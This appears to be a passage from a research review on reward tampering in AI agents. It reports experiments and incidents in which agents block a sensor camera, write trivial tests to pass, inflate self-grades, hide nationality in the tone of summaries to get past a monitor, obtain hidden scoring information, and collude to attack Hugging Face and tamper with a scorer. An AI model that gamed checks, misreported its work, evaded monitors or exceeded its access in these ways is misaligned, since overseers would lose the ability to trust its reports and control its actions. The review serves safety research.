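Farquhar and colleagues use a causal influence diagram to prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every future state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent still has a motive to mislead the judge about its present action, but none to use the current step to set up a false reward at the next.

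Only one of the three MONA experiments involves tampering with a sensor. In a small grid, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera's view with one box, push in the other, and then push in the first. Pushing in one box in 10 steps would earn 0.90, while blocking the camera and pushing in both in 30 steps would earn 1.70. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

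This is input tampering. The result is close to what the definitions imply, because the approval came from the value function of a policy that already behaved as intended, and so did not encourage the agent to block the camera. A more informative test added random errors to the approval. With less accurate approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task, but even with large errors, some horizons were long enough for the task and too short for tampering.

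In another experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A separate model rewarded it for valid and correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests, such as a set in which every answer was the same, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high measured reward but scored low on independent tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote better code.

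The designers had asked the model to write part of its own reward function, so this case lies between gaming and reward-function tampering. Both versions received the same supervision, so the optimization horizon probably caused the difference. However, Farquhar and colleagues had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected what it explored.

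In the third experiment, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from its summary alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The task was designed so that nationality always predicted the right decision. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. MONA prevented this when the approval came from a judge's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues then let a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used its result as the approval instead. The model being trained learned to pass nationality to the fixed copy through tone, so MONA's protection depends on keeping real outcomes out of the approval.

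MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers. The approval agents in REALab were similarly short-sighted and had an almost perfect judge, yet they tampered in 18 to 26 percent of episodes when a register was within reach. Designers therefore have to keep each step small enough to evaluate. They also lose strategies that work for reasons no judge can foresee. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they think monitoring is usually enough.

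### Tampering that the reward did not favor

In the camera task, the agents that blocked the lens earned more reward by doing so. Metoyer (2026) found in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that agents could end up tampering instead of solving the task even when the reward favored solving it.

His agents had three needs that grew over time: to explore, to grasp objects and to open doors. Each need $h_k$ ranged from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. The agent's drive was $D = \sum_k h_k^2$, and it received a reward whenever the drive fell. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final one. Since the drive starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$ and cannot fall below zero, no behavior can earn more than 0.75 from satisfying needs. Some researchers had proposed bounded rewards of this kind as safer targets, because they give the agent less reason to go to extremes.

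The main task was to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps, for an additional reward of up to 1. In half of the runs, Metoyer gave the agent an action that set all its needs to zero. He classes this as input tampering because it changes the reward function's input, not the function itself. The agents were trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. They learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without the tampering action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, the figures were 20 of 20 and 0 of 20.

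An agent that tampered and never solved the task could earn at most 0.75. Metoyer checked 200 sampled layouts, and in all of them tampering once or twice and then solving the task earned at least 1.46. An optimal agent would therefore press the button and then go to the goal. Premise 4 of the informal argument, that controlling the signal earns more reward than doing the task, was false here, but nearly all the trained agents still failed.

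The agents had not settled into compulsive button-pressing either. Their choices stayed close to random, and the share of steps they spent on the button ranged from 6 to 27 percent across settings, against 14 percent for a policy that chose all seven actions equally often. This may be partly because pressing the button removed useful guidance. At the start of an episode, picking up the key relieves a need of 0.5 and gives a reward of about 0.25. If needs grow by 1/160 per step, picking it up ten steps after a press gives about 0.004. That cannot be the whole explanation, since agents with no needs solved the task in 11 of 20 runs, while comparable agents with needs and a button solved it in 1 of 20.

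A penalty of 0.01 per press raised this to 3 of 20, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20 of 20. The remedy is easy to apply if designers know which action to penalize, but then they could also remove the action.

This experiment gives little evidence about which agents have an incentive to tamper, but it shows a limit on what an incentive analysis can predict, because the mere availability of tampering can keep a real learning algorithm from finding the best policy. Language-model agents had a similar problem in a set of small grid tasks. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes their gaming to a failure of exploration, in which capable models settled on locally rewarding strategies before they found the safe one. Larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, did the same, and changing the prompts and the training method did not fix it.

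### Language models that affect their own reward

Language models increasingly evaluate their own work, which gives them a direct way to influence their reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to do a task and then grade their own answers from 0 to 1. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the model also graded itself, but the reward came from an external measure of accuracy. In a control condition, the model gave no grade.

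In a causal influence diagram, the two conditions differ only in whether there is an arrow from the grade to the reward. If the grade is the reward, giving a 1 is the best choice regardless of the answer's quality. Africa and Ting prove this in a lemma, assuming only that honest work earns less than the maximum.

The effect was largest on one-sentence summaries of news articles. The model Llama 3.1 raised its reward to about 0.95 when it controlled the grade, while its measured accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control group. The average grade exceeded accuracy by 0.92 when grades determined the reward and by 0.55 when they did not, so the connection to reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. Part of the rest may arise because Africa and Ting measured accuracy by how much wording a summary shared with a reference summary, and a good summary can share few words.

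Grades that did not affect the reward were not inflated where answers were clearly right or wrong. Cheating also did not always stop a model from doing the task. The other model, Mistral, kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades.

The study shows that training leads models to inflate a grade when that grade is their reward, and that cutting the connection between grade and reward removes much of the effect. The models had no security to overcome, and they did not need to work out where their reward came from, because reinforcement alone would produce the inflation. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without the connection, for example to influence whether people deploy it. Their comparison did not cover this kind of motive.

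In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new environment, which they had not been trained to do. The evidence review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) puts the rate below 1 percent and reports that neither retraining the models not to game the earlier environments nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behavior.

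This is evidence that gaming can generalize to altering the reward process. The formal models do not describe this step because their agents do not carry habits from one environment to another. According to the review, such a curriculum may not arise naturally. The rate of tampering was below 1 percent, and a model with a settled goal of maximizing reward would presumably tamper far more often, unless it overlooked the opportunity or expected to be caught.

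### Scorers as targets in 2026

By 2026, cheating had become common enough to distort measurements of what models can do. METR, an organization that tests advanced AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of software task, measured in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how it scored cheating:

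| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies as cheating. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The model sometimes obtained hidden information about how its answer would be checked.

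In these cases, a model gamed tests during evaluation, when no reward was updating it, so they cannot show it raising its own reward in the formal sense. Training may have taught the model to seek passing scores, or only habits that tend to produce them. METR also notes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. METR would worry more about a later model that showed far less misbehavior, because it might have learned to avoid detection. The REALab agent that trained against the tampering detector is a small example of the same problem.

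A month later, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with each other, and about 700 joined the attack. Many of those that set out to cheat had tasks that were accidentally impossible. According to METR, the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary of the report that agents cited this reason most often in their reasoning, and that they wanted the information to trick or tamper with the scorer.

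Some agents went beyond gaming by trying to interfere with the scorer itself or to falsify the records they expected it to read. If the score had been a training reward, these would have been attempts at reward-function tampering and input tampering, respectively. The agents believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved their tasks in the intended way, but METR understands that OpenAI had not built that check.

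It is less clear whether the agents had reward as a goal. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent interested only in its own score would normally avoid. But an agent with an impossible task had little to lose, and it might have expected useful information in return. The behavior would also fit a broader aim of getting tasks marked as passed, or a habit of persisting no matter what.

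The evidence about motives also comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reveal what caused their actions. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, not from GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The missing test of current-reward evaluation

None of these experiments tests current-reward evaluation, the central design in the theory of reward-function tampering, and a brief search found no direct test of it in a large trained agent. Uesato and colleagues describe how one could build such an agent. It would learn a model of the world and a reward function from observed data, then train its policy entirely inside the model, where its actions cannot move the real blocks. But if the data came from registers the agent had already disturbed, the learned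 reward function could reproduce the corruption.

A common way of training language models has one feature of this design. Developers train a reward model to predict people's preferences and then optimize the language model against it. While the reward model stays fixed, the language model cannot change the function that scores its outputs. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* notes that models trained this way often learn to exploit the reward model's flaws, earning high rewards for incoherent or unwanted text. This finding is consistent with the formal result that protecting a reward function does not correct it. It does not test whether a planner would leave a changeable function alone, because the language model cannot change its reward model.

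REALab would allow a sharper test. In the standard agent's setup, one register carries the current score to the program that computes the reward, and another carries the reward to the agent. The agent can move the blocks in both registers, so it can corrupt either the reward function's input or its output. A current-reward agent that applied its own copy of the program to predicted scores should have no motive to move the blocks in the reward register, but it could still gain by moving those in the score register. If a trained agent tampered with both, either its designers failed to give it the objective assumed in the theory, or the learning algorithm failed to optimize that objective.
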